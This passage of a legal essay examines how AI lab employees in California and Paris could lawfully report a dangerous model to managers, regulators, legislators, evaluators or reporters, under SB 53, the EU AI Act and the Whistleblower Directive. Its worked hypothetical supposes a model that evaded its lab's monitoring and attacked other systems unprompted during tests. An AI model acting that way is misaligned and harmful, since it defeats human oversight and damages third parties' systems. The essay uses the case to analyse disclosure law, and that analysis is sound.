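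The arguments for secrecy and publicity conflict less than they seem to, because secrecy is mostly needed for how a model works or how to attack it, while publicity is mostly needed for what it might do and what managers have neglected. A sensible rule would let staff publish evidence of a serious danger once officials have had a fair chance to act, or immediately if the danger is imminent. It would let them share model designs and unfixed weaknesses only with people who can keep them secret. The rule is hardest to apply when nobody can verify the danger without seeing the design.

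### One document and five recipients

Suppose a researcher at a large AI developer in California has a ten-page memo about a model already on sale. In tests, the model evaded the lab's monitoring and attacked other computer systems without human direction. By the memo's estimate, a real attack could do more than $1 billion in damage. Her managers have put off fixing the model until after the next launch. Assessing such risks is her job, but she knows of no law that requires the fix and no promise in the lab's published safety framework to make it. Three pages describe the model's architecture, and she has also made a copy of the memo without them.

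If she takes either version to her manager, she is not leaking. California's SB 53 should protect her from retaliation if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is as serious as the memo suggests. She should still check that the manager is allowed to see the architecture, since labs restrict some information even among staff.

SB 53 should also protect her if she goes to the state attorney general, and the lab could not use her confidentiality agreement to stop her. The full memo would help the state's experts more, but the lab might sue her for disclosing the architecture, even though it could not lawfully fire her for the report. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to a suspected violation of law, and the danger she is reporting may not break any law. The shorter copy avoids most of the risk of a lawsuit.

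Her position is weaker if she writes to a member of Congress. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", which may not include individual legislators, and California's general whistleblower law protects only reports of suspected violations. Leaving the architecture out of her letter would make a trade-secret lawsuit less likely but would not protect her job. Senator Grassley's bill would probably protect it, since her managers knew of the danger and did not respond adequately, but Congress has not passed the bill.

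What she can share with an outside evaluator depends on her employer's rules. Under Anthropic's terms for METR, she could hand over the shorter copy but not the architecture. Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, which NPR reported, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing the substance of either version, unless OpenAI had approved her in advance. If she ignored the rules, the lab could probably fire her, because SB 53 does not list evaluators as recipients.

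The lab could also fire her for giving either version to a reporter. The shorter copy probably contains no trade secret, since a rival would gain little from learning that managers had delayed a repair, so the lab would mainly have a claim for breach of contract. If she gave the reporter the full memo, the lab could also sue her for disclosing a trade secret.

Her colleague in Paris received the same memo through his own work. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce severe risks, so he may have reasonable grounds to believe that the delay breaches the law. If so, the Whistleblower Directive protects him when he tells his manager or reports to the EU's AI Office or a national authority. It probably doesn't protect a report to California's attorney general or Congress, which are not authorities under the Directive. His protection for a private conversation with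 an evaluator is as uncertain as hers, unless the lab has appointed the evaluator to receive reports.

He can give the shorter copy to a reporter if he has gone to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within the time limit. He need not wait if he has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent or manifest. It would help him show this if the model is on sale and has already attacked systems in tests. Giving the reporter the full memo is riskier, because the Directive protects the disclosure of a trade secret only if he reasonably believed that disclosing it was necessary to reveal the breach. Readers could understand the delayed repair without the three pages on the architecture, so the lab might lawfully dismiss him for including them. Leaving them out could save his job in Paris, but his colleague in California would probably lose hers even if she did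 the same.
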